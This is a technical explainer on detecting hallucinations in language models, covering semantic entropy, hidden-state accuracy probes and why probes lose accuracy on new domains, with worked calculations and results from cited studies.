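Semantic entropy also depends on the form of the question. With ten samples, it can reach 2.30 on an open question but only 0.69 on a yes/no question, which has only two possible answers. Kossen and colleagues note that BioASQ is the only one of their four question sets with many yes/no questions, and that such questions tend to have lower semantic entropy.

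Suppose the company set an entropy threshold of 0.9 using open trivia questions. If seven of ten samples agree on an open question and the other three all differ, the entropy is 0.94 and the detector withholds the answer. If the model is guessing at a yes/no question and the samples split five to five, the entropy is only 0.69 and the answer passes, even though fewer samples agree.

Among yes/no questions alone, the scores may still rank answers well, and a separate, lower threshold would be enough. When the company scores both kinds of question together, the AUROC can also fall, because fairly certain answers to open questions get higher uncertainty scores than guesses on yes/no questions. An operator who sees only the combined AUROC might conclude that the model's samples no longer help detect unreliable answers.

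Guesses also agree by chance more often on yes/no questions than on questions with many possible answers. If the model is equally likely to say yes or no, three samples all agree one time in 4, and five all agree one time in 16. With ten equally likely answers, three samples all agree only one time in 100. Methods that draw few samples are therefore more vulnerable to a shift towards yes/no questions.

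Questions with several correct answers cause false alarms. If ten samples name five suitable blood pressure drugs twice each, the semantic entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, even though every answer is correct. Grouping merges different wordings of one fact, but when the answers are different facts, semantic entropy can't distinguish a model that has learned five good answers from one that is guessing among five bad ones. Li and colleagues describe semantic entropy as suitable for tasks with multiple valid answers, which is true only if those answers are different wordings of the same fact.

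### Longer answers

Answer length can vary between models on the same questions. On the same five sets of questions, Nguyen and colleagues found that answers averaged 4.1 words for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.9 for Phi-3 Mini, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B. Longer answers tend to form more groups, so upgrading a model may raise entropy for reasons unrelated to error.

Liu measured how much length alone can change the scores. Qwen3 14B answered 50 TruthfulQA questions with limits of 40, 100 and 200 tokens, and Liu grouped ten samples per question at each limit. Mean entropy rose from 0.68 to 1.77 and then to 1.93. A threshold of 1 would be above the mean at the shortest limit and far below it at the other two. Part of this increase occurs because Liu groups answers by how many pairs of adjacent characters they share, and that overlap tends to shrink as texts get longer, even if their meaning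 stays the same.

Longer answers may at first only raise the scores. But if all ten samples form separate groups on most questions, the counting version gives most right and wrong answers the same score, 2.30, and its AUROC moves towards 0.5. Scores from the version that uses token probabilities still vary, but Nguyen and colleagues note that with long outputs this version often reduces to the older entropy measure, which doesn't group answers. That older measure detected errors less well in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

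### What preference training does to the samples

Most chat models go through preference training, in which developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train the model to produce the preferred kind. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a separate model to predict people's preferences, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons directly. Either method can make a model's sampled answers more similar to one another.

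*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains why. When people disagree about which answer is better, the best policy under the usual training objective gives the majority's choice far more than its share of the probability. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and a fraction p of people prefer the first. With full optimization, the odds of the first answer become

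(p/(1 − p))^(1/β),

where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If p is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. The entropy over the two answers falls from 0.69 to 0.09. Real training needn't reach this optimum, but nothing in the formula depends on whether the preferred answer is correct.

There is some direct evidence that further training after pretraining makes a model's responses less varied. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that response entropy declined continuously during RLHF. Liu drew ten samples for each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from two versions of Qwen3 14B. All ten samples fell into one group for 1.0% of the questions in the base version, which was trained only to predict text, and for 28.5% in the version trained to follow instructions.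 Mean entropy was 2.16 in the base version and 0.83 in the instruction-trained version.

The effect varies greatly between models. The single-group rate was 5.5% for the instruction-trained Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. Liu also followed two models through their stages of training. For Zephyr, which is built on Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after DPO. For Tulu 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 0% until the last stage, which combined DPO with another kind of reinforcement learning, and 0.5% afterwards.

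Liu's results only partly support the preprint's claim that DPO caused the loss of variety. In Zephyr, training on example answers reduced the average number of groups by about as much as DPO did. The change in Qwen3 was much larger, but it can't be attributed to either stage because the developers haven't published a version from between them. The preprint has a single author, who used compressed 4-bit models and grouped answers by overlapping characters. When Liu allowed longer answers, Qwen3's single-group rate fell from 32% to 8%. Operators would do better to measure the rate on their own model and questions than to rely on these figures.

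Semantic entropy can still be useful after preference training, since Farquhar and colleagues got their 2024 results with chat models. When samples become more similar, a given level of agreement may correspond to a different error rate before agreement stops being useful for ranking answers by reliability.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of samples giving the most common answer with how often that answer was right. It used 50 samples per question from Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, including open-weight ones of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The two measures matched closely in base models giving short answers, but instruction-trained models were typically overconfident. The version of Mistral 7B trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one trained only on example answers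 were better calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. A base model learns by assigning probabilities to real text, so if it is systematically too sure of its answers, it can improve its training score by becoming less sure. Preference training doesn't give a model this incentive to match its confidence to its accuracy.

Overconfidence alone needn't make the ranking of answers worse. If answers with 50% agreement move to 80% and those with 70% move to 90%, their order stays the same, but a rule that accepts anything above 75% will now accept both. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration, not AUROC, so their results are evidence that scores move but not that detection gets worse.

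Asking a model to reason step by step can instead make its agreement scores too low. On school arithmetic problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but a substantial share of the samples disagreed with it. A detector using a threshold chosen for direct answers could therefore withhold many correct answers.

Uncertainty scores also depend on model size. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 uncertainty measures on trivia, arithmetic and programming, with models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and DeepSeek-V3, and found that larger models had lower scores. Part of this drop is expected from a good detector, because larger models also make fewer mistakes, but a threshold set on a small model may flag too few answers when a larger model replaces it.

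Developers can also train a model to vary its answers more. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on several wordings of each correct answer, then used DPO to favor varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.71 to 0.76, averaged over the three models and three sets of questions. Ordinary fine-tuning without the varied wordings raised it to 0.74, so only about half of the improvement came from the added variety.

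## How probes predict errors from hidden states

Probes can detect some of the self-consistent errors that sampling-based methods miss. The most direct kind, an accuracy probe, learns from answers labelled right or wrong. It then scores each new answer using hidden states the model already computes.

### Building an accuracy probe

The company with the trivia assistant could build one in five steps:

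1. Collect a few thousand questions with reference answers.
2. Have the model answer each question, usually with its greedy answer.
3. Label each answer y = 1 if it is wrong and y = 0 if it is right.
4. Save the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts y from h.

Logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

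p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. In Llama 2 7B, h has 4,096 numbers, but this example uses two. If h = (0.8, 0.3), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the sum is 0.8 and p is 0.69, so the probe estimates a 69% chance that the answer is wrong.

Training chooses w and b to minimize the cross-entropy loss over the n training answers:

−(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

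An answer with a predicted error probability of p = 0.69 adds 0.37 to the sum if it is wrong and 1.17 if it is right, so the probe's most confident mistakes add the most to it.

A probe can easily fit its training data too closely. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 examples for short answers, fewer than the number of weights in the probe. With so few examples, a linear classifier can usually reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights to the loss and test the probe on answers it wasn't trained on. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), one probe for Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.95 on its training data but 0.74 on separate test answers.

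A probe learns to predict its training labels, however they were assigned. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, label an answer correct if it shares enough words with the reference answer, and count refusals as errors. A probe could therefore raise its score by recognizing "I don't know", which readers can spot without a probe. This probably mattered little for their trivia and search questions, where at most 1.4% of the greedy test answers contained a typical refusal phrase.

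A probe's output isn't always a usable probability. If only a quarter of the training answers are wrong, developers often count each wrong answer three times in the loss, so that both classes carry equal weight. Salehmohamed and colleagues use this kind of weighting. In this example, it triples the odds of error that the probe learns, so an answer with a true risk of 25% gets a score of 0.5. The ranking of answers can stay the same, but an operator who reads 0.5 as an even chance of error would overestimate the risk.

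### Choosing the layer and the token

Probes often work best on layers past the first third of the model, but the best layer varies. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained a probe at every layer of three chat models compressed to 4 bits per weight. On three published question sets, the best layers were between 13 and 18 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and between 19 and 25 of 28 for Qwen2.5 7B. Layers near the best one worked almost as well, and Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02.

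In other experiments, the best layer was elsewhere. For accuracy probes, Kossen and colleagues chose layers 12 to 16 of 32 on Mistral 7B, but layers among the last six of 80 on Llama 2 70B. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes to find unsupported passages in text based on a source, and the probes reached 95% of their peak performance by layer 4. An operator would do better to compare layers on the model in use than to reuse a layer number from a paper.

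One reason to avoid the top layer is that its hidden state mostly serves to predict the next token. At the end of a full sentence, that token may reflect grammar or punctuation rather than whether the claim is right. Kossen and colleagues suggest this is why their probes performed best at intermediate layers more often for full-sentence answers than for short ones.

Comparing layers requires a validation set separate from the test set. Aiersilan apparently picked the best layer by its test score, with about 80 test items per question set. An AUROC of 0.91 on 80 items has a standard error of about 0.03, so the highest score among roughly 30 layers will tend to be partly due to chance.

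A probe that reads the hidden state at the question's last token can only estimate how likely the model is to get that question wrong, because that state is the same whatever answer follows. It would give the same score to "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" as answers to the same question. The hidden state at the answer's last token also depends on the answer, so a probe there can in principle score the two differently.

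With short greedy answers, this advantage is small. Kossen and colleagues found that accuracy probes did about equally well at either position when the training and test questions came from the same set. Much of the risk of error probably comes from the question, because some facts are obscure and the model is likely to get them wrong however it phrases the answer.

The answer's last token matters more when an operator compares several answers to one question. Suresh and colleagues tested linear probes on answers sampled at a temperature of 1. For the original Llama 7B, a probe trained only on greedy answers had an average AUROC of 0.76. Adding eight to ten sampled answers per training question, each with its own label, raised the average to 0.89.

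### Linear and multilayer probes

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. A multilayer probe passes them through one or more intermediate layers, so it can learn that one number matters only when another is large. SAPLMA, an early multilayer probe introduced by Azaria and Mitchell in 2023, classified a model's statements as true or false. Aiersilan compared a linear probe with one that had two intermediate layers, across three models and four sets of questions. Their AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 in all twelve combinations.

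Suresh and colleagues found similar results on five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their multilayer probe's average AUROC was between 0.005 lower and 0.010 higher than the linear probe's. If a linear probe works nearly as well, the information lies close to a single direction in the space of hidden states, and a more complex classifier mainly increases the risk of overfitting.

Giving the probe more of the model's hidden states can help more than making it nonlinear. Suresh and colleagues' method trains a small transformer on the sequence of hidden states from all layers. It improved on the linear probe by 0.001 to 0.025, depending on the model. Salehmohamed and colleagues report a larger gain with Llama 2 7B on SQuAD v2, a set of Wikipedia questions that includes some the given passage can't answer. A multilayer probe on the average of all hidden states had an AUROC of 0.74, while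 a transformer that used the hidden states from every layer and token reached 0.86. Averaging discards a lot of information, so a linear probe on one well-chosen state might have closed part of that gap, but they didn't test one. Their labels also came from another language model, Mistral 7B, and the preprint gives the total of 10,500 and 5,000 examples as 15,000.

Even the larger probes run quickly. Salehmohamed and colleagues measured 4.3 seconds to generate an answer and at most 7 milliseconds to score it.

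### Training on semantic entropy instead of correctness

Labelling answers right or wrong requires reference answers or human reviewers, and the company may have neither for the clinic's questions. Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probe doesn't need these labels because it learns to predict how much the model's sampled answers would disagree.

Each training example pairs a hidden state from the greedy answer, as for an accuracy probe, with a label based on semantic entropy. The counting version of semantic entropy is computed from ten more samples, and the label is 1 if the entropy is above a threshold γ and 0 if it is below. A logistic regression learns to predict this label from the hidden state. Labelling 2,000 questions takes 22,000 generated answers, but nobody has to check them. In use, the probe needs only one hidden state per question.

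The threshold γ is the value that makes the two groups as uniform as possible. It minimizes

Σ_low (H − H̄_low)² + Σ_high (H − H̄_high)²,

where H is a question's semantic entropy and H̄ is the mean of its group. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0. Splitting them between 0.5 and 1.5 gives a total of 0.17 + 0.13, or about 0.29 before rounding. Splitting between 0 and 0.5 gives 1.17, and splitting between 1.5 and 2.0 gives 1.50, so the rule puts γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Kossen and colleagues also tried making the two groups equal in size, which worked slightly less well.

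Whether a question is labelled high-entropy therefore depends on the other questions in the training set. The same question could be labelled high-entropy in a set where the model's answers are mostly consistent, and low-entropy in a set where they mostly vary.

Kossen and colleagues tested these probes on Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, with questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions (real Google searches). For short answers, the probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They did only slightly worse when they used the hidden state at the question's last token, before the model began its answer. The best layers for predicting entropy were often different from the best layers for predicting accuracy. In Mistral 7B, they were layers 28 to 32 for entropy and 12 to 16 for accuracy.

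Semantic entropy probes are used to detect errors, although they are trained to predict entropy, without correctness labels. On familiar question sets, they still detected errors about as well as accuracy probes did. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.020 lower to 0.028 higher, depending on the model and answer length.

However, semantic entropy is low when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, so even a probe that predicted it perfectly would give these errors low scores. An accuracy probe's training data includes such errors, labeled as wrong.

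### One score per token

With a long answer, the user needs to know which part to doubt. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear probe to score every token as the model writes it. The probe applies the same formula as before to each token's hidden state, taken 95% of the way through the model's layers (layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B).

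Labelling individual tokens is the hard part. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for evidence about each name, date, citation or similar detail in the models' answers. Details without clear support counted as errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a separate test on Wikipedia text with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes will therefore be due to incorrect labels.

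A labelled phrase is often longer than the error in it. If an answer recommends an antibiotic "for 21 days" and the right number is 7, only "21" is wrong, but all three words carry the label 1. Suppose the probe scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. Judged word by word, the cross-entropy loss is 2.30 + 0.11 + 1.61 = 4.02, and training would push up the scores of "for" and "days". Judged by its highest score alone, the phrase costs only 0.11. Obeso and colleagues combine the two:

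(1 − ω) Σ_tokens a · CE(y, p) + ω Σ_phrases CE(y, max p),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss for one item, and a is 10 for tokens inside a labelled phrase and 1 elsewhere. During training ω rises from 0 to 1. The word-by-word loss gives the probe a rough idea of where errors occur, and the phrase loss then lets it concentrate on the tokens that matter. For a correct phrase, the highest score has to be low, so every token in it must score low.

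To improve detection, Obeso and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to the language model's weights. On LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long, detailed answers, the AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.89 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.87 to 0.90 with Llama 3.3 70B. Unlike a plain probe, adapters can change what the model writes. Penalizing such changes during training kept the 8B model's outputs close to the original with almost no reduction in detection performance.

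The probes still miss many errors. When the threshold let through 90% of the supported details, the adapter version caught 68% of the errors with the smaller model and 72% with the larger one. Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to stop an answer midway and decline the question. Reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

The method is also aimed more at false details than at false relations. For example, an answer might wrongly claim that a real drug treats a real disease. No single word in that claim is made up, though the labelling procedure sometimes marked whole clauses in such cases.

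### Attention and intermediate predictions

Some detectors use attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. The weights sum to 1, so they have an entropy, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly. If four tokens get equal weight, the entropy is 1.39, and if one gets 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is 0.17. On HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with a passage containing the evidence, Aiersilan found that attention entropy in the first layer alone had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. The first-layer signal didn't carry over to question sets without passages.

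Suresh and colleagues trained probes on the output of single attention heads, the parallel units that compute these weights. The best of these probes did slightly better than a probe on the top layer's hidden state for Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.14 lower for the other three models.

Applying the model's final output step to a lower layer gives the next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped there. A method called DoLa contrasts these early predictions with the final ones to choose better tokens, and a detector could use the same contrast as an input.

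### Accuracy on familiar questions

The table gives results for linear probes on hidden states, with training and test questions from the same sources.

| Study | Models | Questions | Who wrote the answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | TriviaQA | The model | 0.92, 0.95 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | LongFact | The model | 0.85, 0.87 |
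| Suresh and colleagues | Five models, 2B to 8B | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, StrategyQA (average) | The model | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| Aiersilan | Three models, 7B to 8B | TruthfulQA | The benchmark | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Aiersilan | Three models, 7B to 8B | FEVER (claims about Wikipedia facts) | The benchmark | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Aiersilan | Three models, 7B to 8B | HaluEval-QA | The benchmark | Above 0.99 |

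All three studies tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC was 0.92 on TriviaQA in one study and 0.91 on TruthfulQA in another, but averaged only 0.66 in Suresh and colleagues' study. StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require several steps of reasoning, probably explains part of the gap. For the original Llama 7B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.86 on Natural Questions, but 0.65 on StrategyQA. The studies also differ in layer, labels and amount of training data, so it is unclear how much each difference affects the AUROC.

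Aiersilan's results are the least informative about a live assistant because the model read answers supplied by the benchmarks instead of generating its own. Most questions came with both a true and a false answer, and the probe had to classify these statements as true or false. A model's own errors may be harder to detect, because they are answers to which the model assigned a fairly high probability. CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on errors that people had edited into texts did poorly on errors that models had made.

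Probes may also score near-perfectly on HaluEval-QA by detecting differences in length or style rather than truth, since language models wrote the false answers and these may differ from the true ones in such ways. The first-layer attention result is consistent with this explanation, because the first layer has done very little processing and attention can be more spread out over a longer text.

### What a probe has found

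A high AUROC shows that a hidden state contains information related to errors, but that information may not be about truth. Suppose a model answers 50 yes/no questions and 50 open questions, and gets 20% of the yes/no questions and 60% of the open questions wrong. A probe that only recognizes open questions would have an AUROC of 0.71, although it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one within either group.

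Kossen and colleagues found that their semantic entropy probes for Llama 2 7B did very well on BioASQ, even in early layers. They think this was probably because the probes only had to detect which questions were yes/no questions. Testing a probe separately on each type of question would expose this kind of shortcut.

Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the semantic entropy probe responds to a change in what the model knows when the question stays the same. When they added a helpful passage to each TriviaQA question, the probe's typical score fell from around 0.9, in line with the drop in actual entropy. The probe was trained only on questions without passages, so it can't have relied on the topic of the question alone. But the experiment compared distributions of scores, so the probe may still have ranked individual answers by something other than the model's uncertainty.

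A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information when it answers. Aiersilan describes what linear probes expose as "present, but not necessarily used". To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the model's behavior changes. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work that found that certain directions in the hidden states indicate whether a model recognizes a person or thing and influence whether it answers or declines. A newly trained accuracy probe may have learned a different direction, so this finding may not apply to it.

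Obeso and colleagues had each of five models process text that the others had written, and scored it with the reading model's adapter-based probe. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. The reading model hadn't chosen those words, so the probe can't have depended on the writing model's uncertainty. This complicates the idea that probes work by detecting a model's uncertainty about its own answers. The probe may instead have used information about the subject stored in the reading model, which would explain why larger models made better detectors, or features that made-up details tend to share.

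An operator who only wants to flag errors doesn't need to know which explanation is right, as long as new questions resemble the training set. A probe that has learned to associate open questions with errors will keep working on trivia. It would fail on medical questions if the model got yes/no questions about drug interactions wrong more often than open questions about symptoms.

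## Why probes lose accuracy on new data

A probe that predicts errors from a feature of the question, such as its topic or form, loses accuracy when that feature no longer correlates with errors as it did in training. This can happen on new questions even if the hidden states also contain a signal about the answer's truth that hasn't changed.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is a truth signal, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second is a topic cue, 1.5 if the question names a place and −1.5 if it doesn't. In the company's trivia data, the model gets every question about capitals right and every question about film directors wrong. Correct answers therefore lie at (1, 1.5) and wrong ones at (−1, −1.5).

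Either number alone separates the two groups, but the penalty on large weights makes the probe use both. With weights of (1, 1.5), a correct answer scores 1 × 1 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.25, and the squares of the weights add up to 3.25. Reaching the same score with the truth signal alone would take weights of (3.25, 0), whose squares add up to 10.56. So the probe learns the direction (1, 1.5), which gives more weight to the cue than to the truth signal. (A high score here means that an answer looks correct, so an error detector would use its negative.)

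The table shows how the probe scores new questions if the truth signal stays the same and only the cue changes.

| The cue on new questions | Correct answers score | Wrong answers score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 3.25 | −3.25 | 1 |
| 1.5 for every question | 3.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Unrelated to correctness | 3.25 or −1.25 | 1.25 or −3.25 | 0.75 |
| Reversed | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

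If every new question names a place, the probe still ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but a threshold of 0 accepts all the wrong answers. The probe does worse if the link between place names and correct answers reverses. The clinic's visitors might name a place when they ask where to get a vaccination, which the model gets wrong, and name none when they ask about common drugs, which it gets right. Correct answers then lie at (1, −1.5) and score 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, while wrong ones lie at (−1, 1.5) and score 1.25, so the probe ranks every wrong answer above every correct one. Flipping the scores would fix this, but an operator without labelled answers from the clinic wouldn't know to do it.

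Weights of (1, 0) would have worked in all four cases, so the hidden states still contain the information the probe needs. Researchers disagree about whether real hidden states contain a signal like the first number, which means the same thing for every kind of question.

### Evidence that detectors learn cues

Many assistants answer from supplied documents, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. RAGTruth is a collection of such responses in which human annotators marked unsupported content. The responses answer questions, summarize text, or turn JSON records into prose. The annotators marked unsupported content in 86% of the responses Llama 2 7B wrote from JSON records, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

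Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested a rule that uses only the type of task, flagging every data-to-text response and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712. Detectors based on the model's activations did little better. A semantic entropy probe had an AUROC of 0.714, and SAPLMA, the multilayer probe, had 0.704. ReDeEP measures how much the model's attention draws on the supplied documents and how much its feed-forward layers change the hidden state. Its AUROC was 0.733, or 0.746 when it scored longer chunks of text.

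A rule that flags every data-to-text response can do this well without using the response itself. The precision figures in the same paper imply that about 82% of the data-to-text responses in the test set were unsupported, compared with about 34% of the others. If the three tasks are equally common, the rule catches 54% of the unsupported responses and wrongly flags 12% of the supported ones. The AUROC of a yes/no rule is the average of the share of unsupported responses it catches and the share of supported responses it doesn't flag, here (0.54 + 0.88)/2 = 0.71.

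Dubanowska and colleagues also tested the detectors on one task at a time and then on SQuAD after training or tuning them on RAGTruth. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 2 7B.

| Test data | ReDeEP | Linear probe | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, all tasks together | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Question answering only | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Data-to-text only | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Summaries only | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
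| SQuAD | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Every detector did better on the three tasks together than on any one of them, as would happen if part of its score came from recognizing the task. The hidden states do contain information about the task, since a linear probe on the top layer's hidden state identified the JSON task with an AUROC of 1.0.

The linear probe's AUROC of 0.51 on SQuAD may overstate the loss. On RAGTruth's question-answering and summary tasks, its AUROC matches its recall to four decimal places, which suggests that AUROC was calculated from yes/no decisions instead of scores. If the same is true on SQuAD, the probe could still rank answers well there but score near chance because its threshold was badly placed. However, SAPLMA was also close to chance on SQuAD, and its figures don't have this pattern.

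ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but its tuned settings can be just as specific to the development data. With Llama 3 8B, its AUROC on Dolly, a document-based question set, was 0.62 when tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when tuned on RAGTruth.

Some transfer results are below chance, as in the last row of the two-dimensional example. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) studied detectors that use individual neurons, the units inside a model's feed-forward layers. Each neuron's feature is its activation multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. A logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero selects the few neurons that best predict errors. The experiment covered five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six kinds of question: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and code. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training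 and test questions were of the same kind and 0.563 when they were of different kinds.

With Nemotron Mini 4B, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so in 79% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer got the higher error score. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that neurons which predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in the other. But this is the lowest of 150 transfer results, and the classifier had learned little even about code, where its AUROC was 0.563. The average AUROC for transfer from code to moral questions was 0.508 across the five models. The test sets were also small, with 26 to 264 examples. With 26 examples split evenly between right and wrong answers, a useless classifier's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.12. With Phi-3.5 Mini, a classifier trained on law had an AUROC of 0.256 on moral questions,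 which is stronger evidence because its AUROC on law was 0.768.

Transfer between law and science was unusually good, with an average AUROC of about 0.7 in each direction and 0.87 from law to science with Mistral 7B. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both domains need structured reasoning. Both datasets are also multiple-choice, so the classifiers may have relied on a format cue common to both.

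The clearest reversal comes from a much more controlled test in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the original kind but had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated ones, meaning they nearly always scored false statements above true ones. Probes that detected whether the city and country belong together would produce this result, because a match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. In the middle layers the reversal disappears, and a probe trained on the same data works on both kinds of statement.

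### One truth direction or many

A probe may transfer poorly because it learned cues specific to its training data, a problem that better training data can fix. Another possible explanation is that the model has no general truth signal for a probe to learn, and its hidden states encode correctness differently for arithmetic and trivia. In that case, training a probe on any amount of trivia or arithmetic would not make it accurate on medical questions.

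Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, argue that models have separate signals of correctness for different tasks. They trained linear probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine, using two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. For probes trained and tested on TriviaQA with the instruction-trained Mistral model, using this token instead of the end of the response raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. On other datasets, most probes did better than chance but rarely better than the lowest logit (the raw score behind a token's probability) among the answer's tokens, which needs no training.

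Probes did transfer between datasets that need similar skills, both among three sets of factual questions and among three sets that test common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" truth signals. If anything, their results overstate how well the probes would work as detectors, because they measure transfer by the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. By that measure, the 0.210 from code to moral questions would count as 0.790. The measure is suitable for testing whether a direction contains any information, but an operator needs to know in advance which end of the scale means "wrong".

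Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared the probes' weights. The cosine similarity of two lists of weights is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Across seven datasets, with Qwen2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exception was the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a similarity above 0.7 and also transferred well between the two datasets. The correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59.

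"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these figures. Hidden states in this model have 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large nearly always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. A cosine of 0.3 therefore suggests that two probes share something, though not enough for good detection. In a more telling experiment, Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of the datasets and tested them on the seventh. Performance dropped substantially whichever dataset was held out. They also could not recover a good probe for the seventh dataset from the best weighted sum of the other six probes, even though they used labels from the seventh to choose the weights.

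Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that training a probe on more varied data improved its accuracy on new datasets. In their tests on Llama 2 7B, where chance accuracy was 50%, a linear probe trained only on TruthfulQA was right 82% of the time on new TruthfulQA examples but 54% of the time on eight other datasets. A probe trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task reached 69% on the same eight, which came from three kinds of task absent from its training data. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%.

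Training on varied data raised the probe's accuracy from close to chance to somewhat better than asking the model a simple question, which is evidence for a weak shared signal. But the model didn't write most of the wrong answers. GPT-4 wrote those for the trivia questions, for example, so the probe may have learned to recognize a writing style, as Aiersilan's may have on HaluEval-QA. Azizian and colleagues used answers that the models generated themselves and had only six training datasets, so the two experiments contradict each other less directly than the papers' titles suggest.

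Another argument for a general direction is that it may appear only in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the negation test on eight Llama models, using statements on six topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. Probes trained on plain statements transferred to negated ones for none of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, and all six in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B. But any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, which is a very low bar for a detector.

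The choice of layer complicates the comparison between models. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13 of Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in each layer follows a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements, and how much follows one that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the stable direction accounted for about 10% and the reversing one for about 38%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the stable direction had the larger share. The 8B model's failures on two topics might therefore have disappeared if the probe had used a slightly later layer.

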